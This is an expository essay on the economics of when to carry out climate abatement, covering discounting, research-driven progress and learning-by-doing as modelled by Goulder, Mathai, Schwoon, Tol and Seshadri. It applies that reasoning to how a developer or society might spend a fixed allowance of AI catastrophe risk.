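# Learning-by-doing and research-driven progress in the timing of climate abatement, and what they imply for spending an AI risk allowance

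## The timing question in climate policy and in AI risk

Economists have studied the timing of climate abatement since the 1990s. A climate target leaves the world a roughly fixed total of carbon dioxide that it can still emit, and governments have to decide how much of it to use now and how much to keep for later. A similar question arises in artificial intelligence if a developer, or a whole society, agrees on a total probability of catastrophe that it will not exceed. In both cases, the answer depends on what people expect to learn over time and which activities they expect to learn it from. Most of the theory comes from work on the climate question.

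Abatement means cutting emissions below business as usual, the economists' term for what they would otherwise be. The carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that the world can still emit without breaching a climate target. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (Global Carbon Project, November 2026) put the remaining budget for 1.5°C of warming at 150 billion tonnes, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate of 43.3 billion tonnes a year.

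The budget can be a single number because warming from carbon dioxide depends almost entirely on total emissions and very little on when they occur. Seshadri (2018) used this relationship to model least-cost abatement in *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions*. Most modellers in the 1990s instead used a ceiling on the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, usually 550 parts per million, about twice the pre-industrial level. The Global Carbon Project expects a concentration of 427.7 parts per million in 2026.

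### Why the cheapest plan starts slowly

The marginal cost of abatement is the cost of the last tonne cut. It rises with the amount cut in any one year, because people start with cheap measures, such as better insulation and more efficient appliances, and turn to expensive ones only when those run out. On its own, this is a reason to spread abatement evenly over the years, since concentrating it in one year would require more of the expensive measures.

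Discounting favours later abatement because money invested today earns a return, so a future cost counts for less than the same cost now. Richard Richels of the Electric Power Research Institute and three co-authors gave an example in *Climate Change*, the workshop proceedings that Nakicenovic, Nordhaus and colleagues (1996) edited. Suppose that removing a tonne of carbon costs 100 dollars in any year and that capital earns 5 percent. Removing the tonne immediately takes the full 100 dollars, but removing it in 2020 takes an initial investment of only 31 dollars, which grows to 100 by then.

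Now take a planner whose schedule has the last tonne costing 100 dollars both today and in 2020. The planner can emit one more tonne today and one fewer in 2020, which leaves the total unchanged and saves 69 dollars in today's money. The same swap stays worthwhile for a while. With each repetition today's marginal cost falls, because the dearest measures drop out of the plan, and the marginal cost in 2020 rises. The gains run out when the last tonne in 2020 costs a little over three times the last tonne today. Along the cheapest path, then, marginal cost rises at the rate of interest:

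$$c_t = c_0(1+r)^t$$

where $c_t$ is the marginal cost in year $t$ and $r$ the interest rate. Seshadri derives the same rule for a carbon tax. If twice the abatement means twice the marginal cost, abatement also grows by 5 percent a year, and after fifty years it stands at more than eleven times its starting level. Nobody has learned anything in this calculation, and no technology has become cheaper. Economic growth steepens the path further in Seshadri's model, since a larger economy has more emissions to cut.

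A concentration ceiling adds another reason for delay. Oceans and plants gradually absorb part of what people emit, and they have more time to absorb a tonne emitted early. Tol (1998), in *The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement*, represented this with weights. In his illustrative numbers, a tonne from the first decade counts 0.16 towards the limit and a tonne from the second decade 0.20, which by itself justifies a marginal cost 25 percent higher in the second decade. Under a carbon budget this reason mostly disappears, because a tonne uses up nearly the same amount of the budget whenever it is emitted, but discounting is still a reason for delay.

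This reasoning leads to the no-learning plan, the cheapest path of abatement when policy induces no technical progress. Abatement starts low but not at zero, since Tol showed that the plan includes some in the first year whenever the limit constrains emissions. "Earlier" and "later" mean relative to this plan, so a model in which learning favours earlier abatement may still put most of the abatement in the second half of the century, but less than the no-learning plan would.

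### The dispute of the 1990s

The argument over timing became public with a short paper in *Nature*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel on the subject, had drawn illustrative paths for stabilising carbon dioxide at levels from 350 to 750 parts per million, without asking whether economies could realistically follow them. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, drew new paths that took economic considerations into account. Theirs stayed close to business as usual for decades and then bent sharply down. In the central case, for 550 parts per million, emissions climbed for forty years from just under 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year to a peak about 4 billion tonnes higher. (A tonne of carbon corresponds to about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.)

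Two of their reasons were discounting and natural uptake, already described. The third was that power stations, houses and vehicles last a long time, so a quick change is expensive because owners must scrap equipment before it wears out. The fourth was that technical progress would make substitutes for fossil fuel cheaper later, so it made sense to wait for them.

The *Nature* paper discussed these considerations qualitatively, without an economic model. Its three authors and Howard Gruenspecht presented some of the missing economics at the workshop whose proceedings Nakicenovic and colleagues edited. They took a proposal for rich countries to cut emissions to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2010 and hold them there, added up the emissions it would allow from 2000 to 2050, and let each region use that total on the cheapest schedule. In all four of their energy-economy models, some of the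 cuts moved to later years. Flexible timing and trading between countries together lowered the cost by more than 80 percent. They added that the argument did not justify putting off cuts indefinitely, and that in this case the total was too small to allow business as usual even in the early years.

Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998) observed that people often took the *Nature* paper as advice to do nothing, when it should have drawn attention to the difference between action and abatement. A government that funds solar research, for example, is acting on climate change without lowering this year's emissions, and Wigley and colleagues favoured action of that kind.

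The best-known reply was *The Timing of CO2 Emissions Abatement* (Grubb 1998), by Michael Grubb, then at the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London. It offers a counter-argument to every economic argument for deferral. Discounting, for instance, applies to climate damage as well as to the cost of cutting emissions, and deferral brings the damage nearer. A model with a fixed concentration ceiling leaves that damage out entirely. Nor did anyone know the right ceiling. If the world followed the path to 550 ppm and then found that it needed 450, inertia, the extra cost of changing course quickly, would make the correction very expensive.

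Grubb's main objection was that the modellers had treated technological progress as exogenous, meaning that costs fell at a rate fixed in advance, whatever anyone did about emissions. He called the resulting advice "do R&D, then sprint". He thought it got the causes wrong, because companies do most research and development, and they do it in pursuit of markets. The cost of wind power fell threefold in the 1980s, after California had created an artificial market for it and then steadily tightened the support. If abatement itself brings costs down, waiting only postpones the cheap options. Grubb preferred a "steady walk", which meant taking the low-cost measures now, avoiding large-scale use of immature technology, and easing off whenever the next step looked too expensive.

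Richels and his co-authors had partly anticipated this. They granted that assuming fixed rates of progress might overstate the cost of a carbon limit, but pointed out that faster innovation in energy could draw talent and money away from the rest of the economy, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Grubb found little evidence of such a diversion but conceded that the question needed study, and neither side had the data to settle it.

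Tol also doubted the assumption of a single planner who lives long enough to carry out the plan. The cheapest path leaves the highest costs to people who had no part in choosing the target, and they have a reason to relax the target when those costs come due.

Later work has mostly supported the shape of the path that Wigley and colleagues drew. Grubler and Messner (1998), in *Technological Change and the Timing of Mitigation Measures*, found the same pattern for 550 parts per million using a detailed model of the energy system. Tol found that abatement starts low and rises in most cases, with or without induced progress, but that the starting level is very sensitive to assumptions about technology. The real disagreement was therefore over how low to start, and it was narrower than the rhetoric suggested. According to *Climate change policy targets and the role of technological change* (2000),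 Wigley and colleagues thought long deferral cheaper for ceilings above 450 parts per million, while Grubb wanted some immediate cuts for ceilings below 550, so their recommendations conflict only between those figures.

### Ways of learning

Grubb's reply did not distinguish what firms learn by building and selling from what they discover in laboratories because they expect a market. We cannot use the Californian turbines to tell the two effects apart, because the makers were doing both. The distinction matters a great deal for timing, and it is central to a model by the economists Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai.

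Induced technical change is technical progress caused by policy, by whatever route. For example, if a town starts charging households for each bag of rubbish and local shops respond by devising refillable packaging, that packaging is an induced technical change.

Learning-by-doing is improvement that comes from carrying out an activity and grows with experience. A baker's thousandth loaf takes less time and flour than the first. Engineers usually express the effect as a percentage fall in cost for every doubling of cumulative production. *Technological Change and Diffusion as a Learning Process* (Nakicenovic 1997) gives a typical range of 10 to 30 percent for energy technologies.

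Research-driven progress is improvement that comes from spending on research and development, without using the technology at scale. The same baker could bake nothing and pay a food chemist to develop a better dough.

Learning by waiting is improvement or information that arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. A hiker can hear the evening forecast whether she waits at home or sets out at noon with a radio. In climate policy the usual example is knowledge about damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied how to manage a risk while news about its true size is still coming in. The exogenous progress in the 1990s models is also learning by waiting, because in those models solar panels became cheaper simply as time passed. Nakicenovic denied that energy technology behaves this way. He held that postponement by itself brings few benefits, and that costs fall only if someone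 invests in the new technology early enough.

The IPCC's *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions*, part of the panel's third assessment, acknowledged that economists had no adequate account of how policy induces progress, only partial models that did not always agree.

### A risk allowance for AI

A risk allowance is a fixed total probability of AI catastrophe that a developer or society agrees not to exceed over a stated period. No regulator has set one, but several proposals come close. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers state a risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed. They model this on aviation, where the US regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. When they wrote, no AI developer had published such a figure. The AI Futures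 Project, a forecasting group, has since proposed capping existential risk at 1 percent per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

These limits apply to a rate, so the risk can still add up to a large total over time. Gan (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards sum to a cumulative hazard $H$, which corresponds to a probability of $1 - e^{-H}$. A company that stayed at exactly 0.01 a month would reach a cumulative hazard of 0.12 after one year, or a probability of about 11 percent, and 0.6 after five years, or about 45 percent. A monthly cap also leaves a company little choice about timing, because it cannot save one month's unused risk for later. An allowance, like a carbon budget, fixes the total and leaves the schedule open.

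The carbon comparison had already appeared about ten years ago in an online discussion titled *Risk contracts*, where one participant wrote of "existential risk emissions" and suggested an initial budget of one in a quadrillion for each person alive in 2016. Across the whole population that comes to less than one chance in a hundred thousand, a far stricter limit than 1 percent a month.

A developer spends the allowance by doing anything that adds to cumulative hazard. An allowance of 10 percent over ten years corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.105. A developer that runs a system with a hazard of 0.001 a month uses up 0.001 of it every month, even if nothing goes wrong. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes two sources of hazard. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in the world and grows with the time it spends there. Step hazard comes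 from advancing to a stronger system and depends on how much capability increases, regardless of how long the increase takes. Pausing development stops step hazard during the pause, but existing systems continue to use up the allowance.

Estimates of how much of an AI risk allowance has been used would be much rougher than those for carbon. Statisticians can estimate emissions from the fuel people burn, but the hazard of an AI system is a matter of judgement, and two competent assessors could differ by a factor of ten. An allowance is still useful for thinking about timing, because the question of when to use it has the same form as it does for carbon, even if the amounts are uncertain.

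In the AI comparison, abatement means giving up an activity that carries catastrophic risk, or making it safer. Abating early therefore means spending the budget late. A developer that holds back a risky system this year keeps more of its risk allowance for later years, just as a country that cuts emissions hard this decade keeps more of its carbon budget for the next. Front-loading means using more of the allowance early. For example, a developer that spent 0.08 of its 0.105 in the first two years would have 0.025 left for the other eight.

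## Why research-driven progress favours later abatement

Governments that expect research to make abatement cheaper have a reason to leave more of it for later. Discounting already puts most of the abatement late in the no-learning plan, so what matters is the extra delay from research. Goulder and Mathai (1998), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, worked this out with a model that later authors have mostly built on or disputed.

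Suppose that a country has to cut 12 million tonnes in total and can do so at two dates, far enough apart for invested money to triple in between (about 22 years at 5 percent). At each date, the marginal cost starts at zero and rises by 10 dollars per tonne with each million tonnes cut. In the cheapest plan, the last tonne costs three times as much at the second date as at the first. The country therefore cuts 3 million tonnes at the first date, when the last tonne costs 30 dollars, and 9 million at the second, when it costs 90.

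If research lowers all costs at the second date by 40 percent, the last tonne cut then under the old plan would cost 54 dollars. That is less than three times 30 dollars, so the country saves money by moving some of its cuts to the second date. The cheapest plan becomes 2 million tonnes at the first date, costing up to 20 dollars a tonne, and 10 million at the second, costing up to 60.

### The planner's problem

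Goulder and Mathai replaced the two dates with continuous time and let a planner decide how much research to buy. The planner chooses abatement $A_t$ and research $I_t$ in every year so as to minimise their total cost, discounted at the rate $r$:

$$\min_{A_t,\,I_t}\int_0^\infty \big[\,C(A_t,H_t)+p(I_t)\,I_t\,\big]\,e^{-rt}\,dt$$

Here $C$ is the cost of abatement, $p(I_t)$ is the price of a unit of research, and $H_t$ is the stock of knowledge about how to abate. Subscripts on $C$ mark derivatives, so $C_A$ is the marginal cost of abatement, or the cost of cutting one more tonne. This marginal cost rises with the amount abated ($C_{AA}>0$). Knowledge lowers both the total cost ($C_H<0$) and the marginal cost ($C_{AH}<0$).

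Two equations describe how concentration and knowledge change over time:

$$\dot S_t=-\delta S_t+E_t-A_t \qquad\qquad \dot H_t=\alpha H_t+k\,\Psi(I_t,H_t)$$

The concentration of carbon dioxide, $S_t$, rises with the part of business-as-usual emissions $E_t$ that the planner does not abate, and falls by a share $\delta$ each year through natural uptake. From year $T$ onwards, the concentration must stay at or below a ceiling. Knowledge grows by itself at the rate $\alpha$, and research adds $\Psi$, which depends on current research and existing knowledge. Induced progress occurs only when the parameter $k$ is above zero. At $k=0$, research produces nothing and the planner follows the no-learning plan.

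Abatement does not appear in the knowledge equation of Goulder and Mathai's model, so abating more does not add to knowledge. This is what makes it a model of research. Schwoon and Tol (2004) later restated the model in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change* to add inertia. With inertia set to zero, their equations reduce to Goulder and Mathai's.

### Two forces on abatement

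The best plan follows a simple rule in every year:

$$C_A(A_t,H_t)=\tau_t$$

The right-hand side is the shadow cost of emissions, the future cost that one more tonne emitted today imposes under the best plan. If the last tonne cost less than $\tau_t$ to abate, the planner would gain by abating more, and if it cost more, by abating less. A carbon tax of $\tau_t$ could lead companies to abate the same amount. Until the ceiling takes effect, the shadow cost grows at the rate $r+\delta$, which is the interest-rate rule for a carbon budget with natural uptake added.

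Now raise $k$ slightly. Knowledge, the shadow cost and abatement may all change, but the rule has to hold both before and after, so its two sides must change by the same amount:

$$C_{AA}\frac{dA_t}{dk}+C_{AH}\frac{dH_t}{dk}=\frac{d\tau_t}{dk}$$

Solving for the change in abatement gives

$$\frac{dA_t}{dk}=\frac{\dfrac{d\tau_t}{dk}-C_{AH}\dfrac{dH_t}{dk}}{C_{AA}}$$

The denominator is positive, so the direction of the change depends on the two terms above it.

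Goulder and Mathai call the first term the shadow-cost effect. Because research will make future abatement cheaper, a tonne emitted today adds less to later abatement costs, so the planner has less reason to avoid it. In the two-date example, the shadow cost at the first date fell from 30 dollars to 20. Goulder and Mathai proved by contradiction that research can never raise the shadow cost. If it did, both terms would increase abatement in every year, and the concentration would end up below the ceiling. The planner would then be paying for unnecessary cuts, so an extra tonne of emissions would cost less than before, which contradicts the assumption that the shadow cost rose.

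The second term, the knowledge-growth effect, raises abatement. It is positive because $C_{AH}$ is negative and has a minus sign in front of it. Better technology lowers the marginal cost of abatement, so more abatement is worth doing at any given carbon tax. Both effects occurred at the second date in the example. The shadow cost fell from 90 dollars to 60, which with the old technology would have reduced abatement from 9 million tonnes to 6 million, but the cheaper technology raised it to 10 million.

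At time zero only the shadow-cost effect operates. Research takes time to produce knowledge, so on the first day the planner has to work with the knowledge that earlier generations left, whether or not research is switched on. That makes $dH_0/dk$ zero, and the formula shrinks to

$$\frac{dA_0}{dk}=\frac{d\tau_0/dk}{C_{AA}}\le 0$$

Initial abatement therefore cannot rise. In later years either effect may be larger, and the algebra does not determine when abatement overtakes the no-learning plan. Abatement must eventually exceed that plan because the ceiling is unchanged and the planner must make up for the smaller early cuts.

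### How large the delay is

The algebra gives only the direction of the change, so Goulder and Mathai also solved the model numerically. They used a discount rate of 5 percent and a ceiling of 550 parts per million, to be met by 2200. They set abatement costs so that cutting emissions by a quarter in 2020 would cost between 0.5 and 4 percent of world output, and set research productivity so that research lowered the direct cost of abatement by about 30 percent.

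Goulder (2004), in *Induced technological change and climate policy*, lists the 30 percent saving among the model's predictions. It is better read as an assumption, because the two authors tuned the model to produce it. But the way the saving varies with the target is a real result. It was only 7 percent for a loose ceiling of 838 parts per million and 51 percent for a ceiling of 350.

The effect on timing was small. Goulder and Mathai called it "very weak" in the working paper and "very slight" in the 2000 journal version. In Goulder's charts, the paths with and without research are almost impossible to tell apart.

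Schwoon and Tol's reconstruction helps explain why research can affect cost so much and timing so little. They had to rebuild business-as-usual emissions from a rough sketch, and the effects they found were slightly smaller than the original ones. In their central case without inertia, research lowered total discounted cost, including the cost of the research, by 22.5 percent. Without research, the optimal carbon tax began at just under 4 dollars per tonne of carbon, reached about 13 dollars by 2025 and passed 100 dollars around 2060. Research lowered the tax by 26.1 percent in every year, because the tax grows at a fixed rate and a lower start therefore lowers the whole path by the same proportion.

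A carbon tax 26 percent lower implies only about 13 percent less abatement in the first year, because in the cost function that Goulder and Mathai chose, marginal cost at low levels of abatement rises roughly with the square of abatement. Discounting has already made early abatement small, so a 13 percent fall is barely visible on a chart covering two or three centuries.

Most of the savings come from better technology, and the planner would get these even without changing the schedule. Schwoon and Tol reach this conclusion from their simulations, and the two-date example also shows it. In that example, research lowered the present-value cost of the cheapest plan from 180 million dollars to 120 million, excluding the cost of the research itself. If the country had kept its old schedule of 3 and 9 million tonnes, it would have paid 126 million. So 54 of the 60 million dollars saved came from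 cheaper technology and only 6 million from moving the cuts.

The table gives Schwoon and Tol's results for the model without inertia when they changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Effect of research on total cost | Effect of research on the carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| Central case (550 ppm, 5 percent discount rate) | −22.5% | −26.1% |
| Ceiling of 650 ppm | −16.1% | −19.1% |
| Ceiling of 450 ppm | −30.6% | −34.4% |
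| Ceiling of 350 ppm | −43.5% | −47.8% |
| Discount rate of 2.5 percent | −29.9% | −34.7% |
| Discount rate of 7.5 percent | −17.8% | −20.3% |
| Research twice as productive | −40.0% | −44.5% |
| Research half as productive | −10.9% | −13.0% |
| Each discovery makes the next one harder | −13.2% | −15.6% |
| No progress without research | −32.2% | −36.1% |

The right-hand column measures the shadow-cost effect, the only one that acts at the start. The effect grows as the ceiling gets stricter, because a stricter ceiling requires more abatement later and research therefore saves more. Research thus reduces early abatement by the largest proportion when the target is most ambitious. But early abatement before this reduction is also much higher under such targets, so a planner aiming for 350 parts per million still abates far more at the start than one aiming for 550.

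In Schwoon and Tol's central case, research lowered abatement throughout the twenty-first century, slightly at first and more in the last 25 years. The extra abatement that makes up for this comes after 2100. Tol's doubt about relying on people who had no part in choosing the target therefore applies more strongly here than in the no-learning plan.

Goulder and Mathai also considered a planner who has no ceiling and weighs the cost of abatement against climate damage. Research still lowers the carbon tax, provided each extra unit of concentration does more damage than the one before. But without a ceiling, the planner chooses a stricter target when abatement becomes cheaper, so total abatement rises, and the increase grows over time. The amounts are small, since research lowers abatement costs by 2.3 percent in this version and raises the net benefit of climate policy by 0.7 percent.

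### Research starts at once

In all of these results the planner postpones some abatement. The planner does not postpone research, for which there is a separate rule:

$$p'(I_t)\,I_t+p(I_t)=\mu_t\,k\,\Psi_I$$

The left-hand side is the cost of one more unit of research. On the right, $\Psi_I$ is the knowledge that the extra unit yields, and $\mu_t$ is the value of a unit of knowledge, which is all it will save on abatement from now on. That value is positive even on the first day, when the planner is abating very little, because knowledge gained then will make all the large cuts that come later cheaper.

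In the numerical version, the planner spends something on research from the start, because the first unit costs almost nothing and has a very high return. Doubling the research done in a year quadruples its cost. Goulder and Mathai assumed this because there are only so many researchers, and a larger programme has to draw them away from other work at rising expense. This rising cost makes a late crash programme a poor substitute for steady spending. In their central case, early knowledge also helps produce more knowledge, because researchers build on what others have found.

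Abatement starts before the research is finished. Goulder reports a cut of about 0.8 percent of world emissions in the first year under the ceiling, and concludes that some abatement must begin immediately. Grubb's phrase "do R&D, then sprint" fits the model only loosely, because the planner abates from the start and speeds up gradually.

A real government would have to give companies a reason to do much of this research. The IPCC concluded that the carbon tax, although lower with research, has to be set up early even if most of the abatement comes later. Goulder illustrates this with a model of the American economy that he built with Stephen Schneider. They compared a carbon tax of 25 dollars a tonne that arrived without warning in year ten with one announced ten years ahead and set slightly lower, so that both cut total emissions by the same amount. Producers of alternative energy increased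 their research as soon as the tax was announced, a decade before anyone paid it. The early announcement reduced the cost to the economy over the century from 273 billion dollars to 181 billion. Part of the saving came from spreading the hiring of researchers and the installation of equipment over more years, and all of it depended on companies believing the announcement.

### Research or simply falling costs

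*Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy; Interaction Between Environmental Taxes and Innovation Externalities* (Gerlagh, Kverndokk and Rosendahl, 2007) reports a 2006 objection by Pade and Greaker that Goulder and Mathai's scenarios with and without research differ in how much progress there is, as well as in where it comes from. In the numerical version, knowledge grows by half a percent a year in both scenarios, and research adds to this in only one. Costs fall further in that scenario, and a planner who expects this will leave more abatement for later, whatever makes costs fall.

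The same objection applies to the two-date example. If the 40 percent reduction had come from a lucky discovery in another industry, the country would have moved the same million tonnes to the second date.

The objection holds completely in Goulder and Mathai's model, where the source of progress doesn't affect the timing of abatement if the amount of progress is the same. Suppose a second planner receives for free, in the same years, all the knowledge that the first planner's research produces. Abatement doesn't affect knowledge in this model, so the second planner faces the same abatement costs, ceiling and discount rate as the first, and will choose the same abatement in every year.

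Greaker and Pade (2008), in *Optimal CO2 abatement and technological change*, ran a comparison of this kind in a model where companies decide how much research to do in response to a carbon tax. They first found the best tax path with research. They then solved for the best path again, treating the resulting inventions as if they had arrived by themselves and adjusting the cost of equipment so that companies used the same amount of it at any given tax as in the first run. In their reference case, with a ceiling of 500 parts per million, the two paths were identical, starting just below 10 dollars and peaking at about 100. The paths differed when Greaker and Pade gave companies a stock of inventions to begin with, let inventors affect one another's costs, or weakened patents. Goulder and Mathai had assumed that other policies corrected any failures in the market for research.

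Their result still holds for a narrower question. Goulder asks only how adding induced progress to the progress that would happen anyway changes the timing of abatement. This is the comparison that matters to a government deciding whether to fund energy research. If the government can fund the research directly and in the right amount, and does so, it can abate slightly less today. (Gerlagh and colleagues find a stronger case for high early carbon taxes when the government cannot fund research this way.) But the comparison does not support the stronger claim that research delays abatement more than other kinds of progress do.

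Research-driven progress still differs from the exogenous progress of the 1990s models, because a government gets the cheap technology only by paying for research in the meantime. The case for less abatement now therefore depends on the research taking place. A government that postponed both abatement and research would face the later cuts without the lower costs that were supposed to justify waiting.

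It also remains true that research gives the planner no reason to abate early. The second planner could copy the first because neither needed to abate to learn. With learning-by-doing, the first planner would abate partly to gain experience, and the second, who already had the knowledge, would not need that extra abatement.

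## When learning-by-doing favours earlier abatement

Goulder and Mathai turned their model of research into a model of learning-by-doing by changing one equation. Knowledge now grows with abatement itself:

$$\dot H_t=\alpha H_t+k\,\Psi(A_t,H_t)$$

The planner no longer buys research and only decides how much to abate each year. The ceiling, the discount rate and the cost of abatement at a given level of knowledge are unchanged. More abatement produces more knowledge ($\Psi_A>0$), but each extra tonne in the same year adds less than the one before ($\Psi_{AA}<0$).

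The usual summary, that learning-by-doing favours early cuts, is too simple even if practice does lower costs. The IPCC's *Learning by Doing (LBD)*, part of the third assessment, called early emission reductions preferable once models include learning-by-doing, and cited a macroeconomic study as unambiguous confirmation. It also warned that modellers usually took their learning rates from technologies that had succeeded, and that the link between experience and cost might not be causal.

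### The value of practice

The planner's rule for abatement gains a term:

$$C_A(A_t,H_t)=\tau_t+\mu_t\,k\,\Psi_A$$

In the research version, the planner abated until the last tonne cost as much as the shadow cost of emissions, $\tau_t$. Here the planner abates beyond that point, because the last tonne also adds to experience. That experience is worth $\mu_t \Psi_A$, where $\Psi_A$ is the knowledge gained from one more tonne and $\mu_t$ is the value of a unit of knowledge. If the shadow cost is 20 dollars and the experience is worth another 10, the planner will pay up to 30 dollars to abate a tonne.

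The effect on initial abatement follows as it did for research, by raising $k$ slightly from zero:

$$\frac{dA_0}{dk}=\frac{\dfrac{d\tau_0}{dk}+\mu_0\Psi_A}{C_{AA}}$$

When progress came from research, the numerator contained only the shadow-cost effect, which is never positive. Schwoon and Tol note that Goulder and Mathai's proof of this also holds for learning-by-doing. Learning-by-doing adds a positive term, $\mu_0\Psi_A$, which Goulder and Mathai call the learning-by-doing effect. Initial abatement rises if this term is larger in magnitude than the shadow-cost effect and falls if it is smaller. The abstract of *Optimal CO2 abatement in the presence of induced technological change* describes the effect on timing as "analytically ambiguous".

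Both terms depend on how much knowledge will save later. With $k$ at zero, a unit of knowledge gained today is worth

$$\mu_0=\int_0^\infty \big(-C_H(A_t,H_t)\big)\,e^{-(r-\alpha)t}\,dt$$

which is the discounted total of everything it will take off future abatement costs. The more the planner intends to abate later, the larger this total is. But cheaper abatement later is also the reason to postpone some of today's. The same fall in future costs therefore gives the planner a reason to practise now and a reason to wait.

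### A two-period example

Suppose that a country has to abate ten units over two periods. Abating $a$ units in a period costs $c\,a^2/2$, so the last unit costs $c\,a$. In the first period $c=1$. The country gives costs in the second period a weight of 0.25, as it would if invested money quadrupled in between (about 28 years at 5 percent). It minimises

$$\frac{a_1^2}{2}+0.25\,c_2\,\frac{a_2^2}{2}\qquad\text{with}\qquad a_1+a_2=10$$

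Without learning, $c_2$ is also 1. The country abates 2 units now and 8 later, so that the last unit abated in each period costs 2 after discounting.

Now let practice lower later costs, so that $c_2=1-0.1a_1$. Abating one more unit now spares the country a unit later, which is worth $0.25\,c_2a_2$. It also lowers $c_2$ by 0.1, which saves $0.25\times0.1\times a_2^2/2$ on the later abatement that remains. The best plan sets the cost of the last unit today equal to the sum of the two:

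$$a_1=0.25\,c_2\,a_2+0.0125\,a_2^2$$

The solution is to abate 2.25 units now and 7.75 later. The first term on the right, the shadow cost, has fallen from 2.00 to 1.50 because later abatement is cheaper. The second term, the value of the practice, adds 0.75, so first-period abatement rises by a quarter of a unit.

With equal weights, learning-by-doing lowers first-period abatement instead. The plan without learning is 5 units in each period. Practice reduces the shadow cost from 5.00 to 3.01, and the value of the practice offsets only 1.50 of that drop, so first-period abatement falls to 4.51.

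The table gives first-period abatement in each case. In the last row, research alone lowers $c_2$ to the level it reached through practice, and the cost of the research is not included.

| | Later costs weighted 0.25 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Practice lowers later costs | 2.25 | 4.51 |
| Research lowers later costs equally | 1.62 | 3.54 |

A simple rule separates the two columns. Let later costs have any weight $w$ and let each unit of practice lower $c_2$ by any amount $k$. Start from the no-learning plan and switch learning on. The $a_1$ units already planned for the first period lower $c_2$ by $ka_1$, which makes it cheaper to defer a unit by $w\,k\,a_1a_2$. Abating one more unit now would take $w\,k\,a_2^2/2$ off the later bill. Bringing abatement forward therefore pays only if

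$$\frac{w\,k\,a_2^2}{2}>w\,k\,a_1a_2\qquad\text{or}\qquad a_2>2a_1$$

Practice brings abatement forward only if the no-learning plan has more than twice as much abatement later as now. The speed of learning cancels out of this condition, so it affects the size of the shift but not its direction. Since $a_1=wa_2$ in the no-learning plan, the condition is that the weight $w$ is below one half. At 5 percent interest, this means the periods must be more than about 14 years apart. The threshold of two comes from the quadratic cost. If costs rose with the cube of abatement, later abatement would have to be more than three times as large.

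The value of practice depends on how much abatement is left to benefit from it. A country that plans to do most of its abatement later gains a lot from extra practice now. If it already plans to do half now, it gains less, and the practice already in the plan makes it attractive to leave more for later.

Practice always leads to more early abatement than research that lowers costs by the same amount, as the last two rows of the table show. For a given $c_2$, the two plans differ only in the value of practice, which is positive. The usual summary is therefore correct when practice is compared with research, but it can be wrong when practice is compared with no learning.

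### Goulder and Mathai's simulations

Quantitative studies differ on the direction of the effect, although Goulder found in his survey that all of them had some abatement starting immediately.

In most of Goulder and Mathai's simulations, learning-by-doing raised initial abatement. In Schwoon and Tol's reconstruction of the central case (550 parts per million), it raised abatement at first and lowered it from about 2030. Learning-by-doing reduced total discounted cost by 35 percent, compared with 22.5 percent for research, partly because the planner pays nothing for the knowledge beyond the cost of abating. The shadow cost, which is the future burden of each tonne of emissions, fell by 36.5 percent. Initial abatement still rose because the value of practice more than offset this fall.

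The exception in Goulder and Mathai's results is a ceiling of 350 parts per million, where learning lowered initial abatement by about 9 percent. Schwoon and Tol found a fall of 7.5 percent at that ceiling and also a fall at 450 parts per million, a case that Goulder and Mathai had not reported. The second finding makes the exception harder to dismiss, because the actual concentration is already well above 350 but still below 450.

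Strict ceilings reverse the result for much the same reason as equal weights do in the two-period example. The planner has to abate a lot from the beginning, so the gap between early and late abatement is smaller. Diminishing returns to learning add to the effect. Schwoon and Tol point out that learning favours early abatement least where early abatement is already high, because another tonne then adds little knowledge and deferring some abatement until costs have fallen is worth more.

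A lower discount rate also raises early abatement, but it did not reverse the result in their reconstruction. At 2.5 percent, learning still noticeably increased initial abatement under the 550 ceiling. The two-period rule predicts the direction of these effects but not where the sign changes in a model that covers centuries.

### Dollars or percentages

The two-period example leaves out learning within the second period, which matters over a longer programme. In the example, second-period units all cost the same, however many the country abates, so experience gained in that period is of no use. In reality, engineers who install wind turbines in 2060 will learn from those installed in 2059, so even late abatement lowers the cost of the abatement that follows it.

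Seshadri allowed for this by letting costs fall continuously with cumulative abatement, $M_t$, under a fixed carbon budget and a fixed end date. He distinguished two forms of learning. Additive learning takes the same number of dollars, $f(M_t)$, off the cost of every tonne. Multiplicative learning takes off the same percentage, by multiplying costs by a factor $h(M_t)$ that starts at one and falls. Suppose there has been enough abatement for either form to save 10 dollars on a tonne that originally cost 50. On a tonne that originally cost 200 dollars, additive learning would still save 10 dollars, while multiplicative learning would save 40.

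Seshadri measured the effect on timing by how fast abatement grows. In the simplest version of his equation, where the average cost of a tonne is proportional to the amount abated that year, the growth rate is

$$\frac{\dot A_t}{A_t}=r+g-\frac{r\,f(M_t)}{c_t}-\frac{A_t}{2}\,\frac{h'(M_t)}{h(M_t)}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of business-as-usual emissions and $c_t$ is what the last tonne would cost without learning. The term with $f$ makes abatement grow more slowly. The term with $h$ makes it grow faster, because $h'$ is negative. The total and the end date are fixed, so slower growth means a higher start and faster growth a lower one. Additive learning therefore brings abatement forward, and multiplicative learning delays it.

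With additive learning, the saving on a tonne depends only on how many tonnes were abated before it. Learning cuts the cost of the billionth tonne by the same number of dollars whether the planner reaches it in 2035 or 2055. The undiscounted savings over the whole programme therefore add up to the same total on any schedule, but discounting makes them worth more if they come sooner.

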